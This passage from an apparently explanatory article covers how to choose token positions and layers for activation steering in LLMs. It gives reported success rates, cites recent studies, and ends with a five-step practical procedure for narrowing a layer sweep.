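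The complete method steered about 95% of 512 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with less than half for earlier methods, but much of this gain came from better vectors. Choosing the token position by attention, without changing the choice of layers, raised the share from 49% to 78%. A vector from one formatting token at the end of the prompt worked for 75% of the fear concepts, while vectors from the next three tokens worked for only about 10%. A researcher who finds no good layer may therefore have read the activations at the wrong token.

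The effect of a prompt on each layer may also help predict a good layer for steering. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) measures how much each layer contributes to the change that a trait-inducing prompt causes in the residual stream. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the layer that an earlier study had chosen for steering was either the last layer with a large contribution or the one after it. This match is encouraging, but it doesn't test whether the rule finds good layers for new traits.

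### Choosing a layer in practice

Together, these scores can narrow a steering sweep to far fewer layers, but they don't replace steering tests. The first step is to decide what steering should change, because the best layers for changing a single answer may differ from those for changing a passage.

1. For a known answer token, compute logit-lens accuracy at every layer. Test the layer where it is highest, leaving out the last one, and also the next-to-last layer, which does almost as well in Gemma-2-2B.
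2. For a behaviour or tone, build a vector at each layer from activations averaged over whole responses. Compute $d'$ from the same activations and test the three highest-ranked layers at about five strengths. In a very deep model, agreement at the end of the prompt can first narrow the range.
3. In both cases, include a layer near the middle and one or two random layers under the same conditions. If the recommended layers do no better, the score has not helped. Rate fluency as well.
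4. If the effect is weak, try activations from another token position before testing more layers. After that, the two-stage sweep is the safer choice, because it tests every layer at least once.
5. Confirm the chosen layer and strength on new prompts.

Steering a single layer may also be too narrow. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the effect of steering was spread over neighbouring layers, so it steered a block of five. The paper chose the block by measuring its effect on the output, and used a separate measure to choose the layer for detecting the behaviour.
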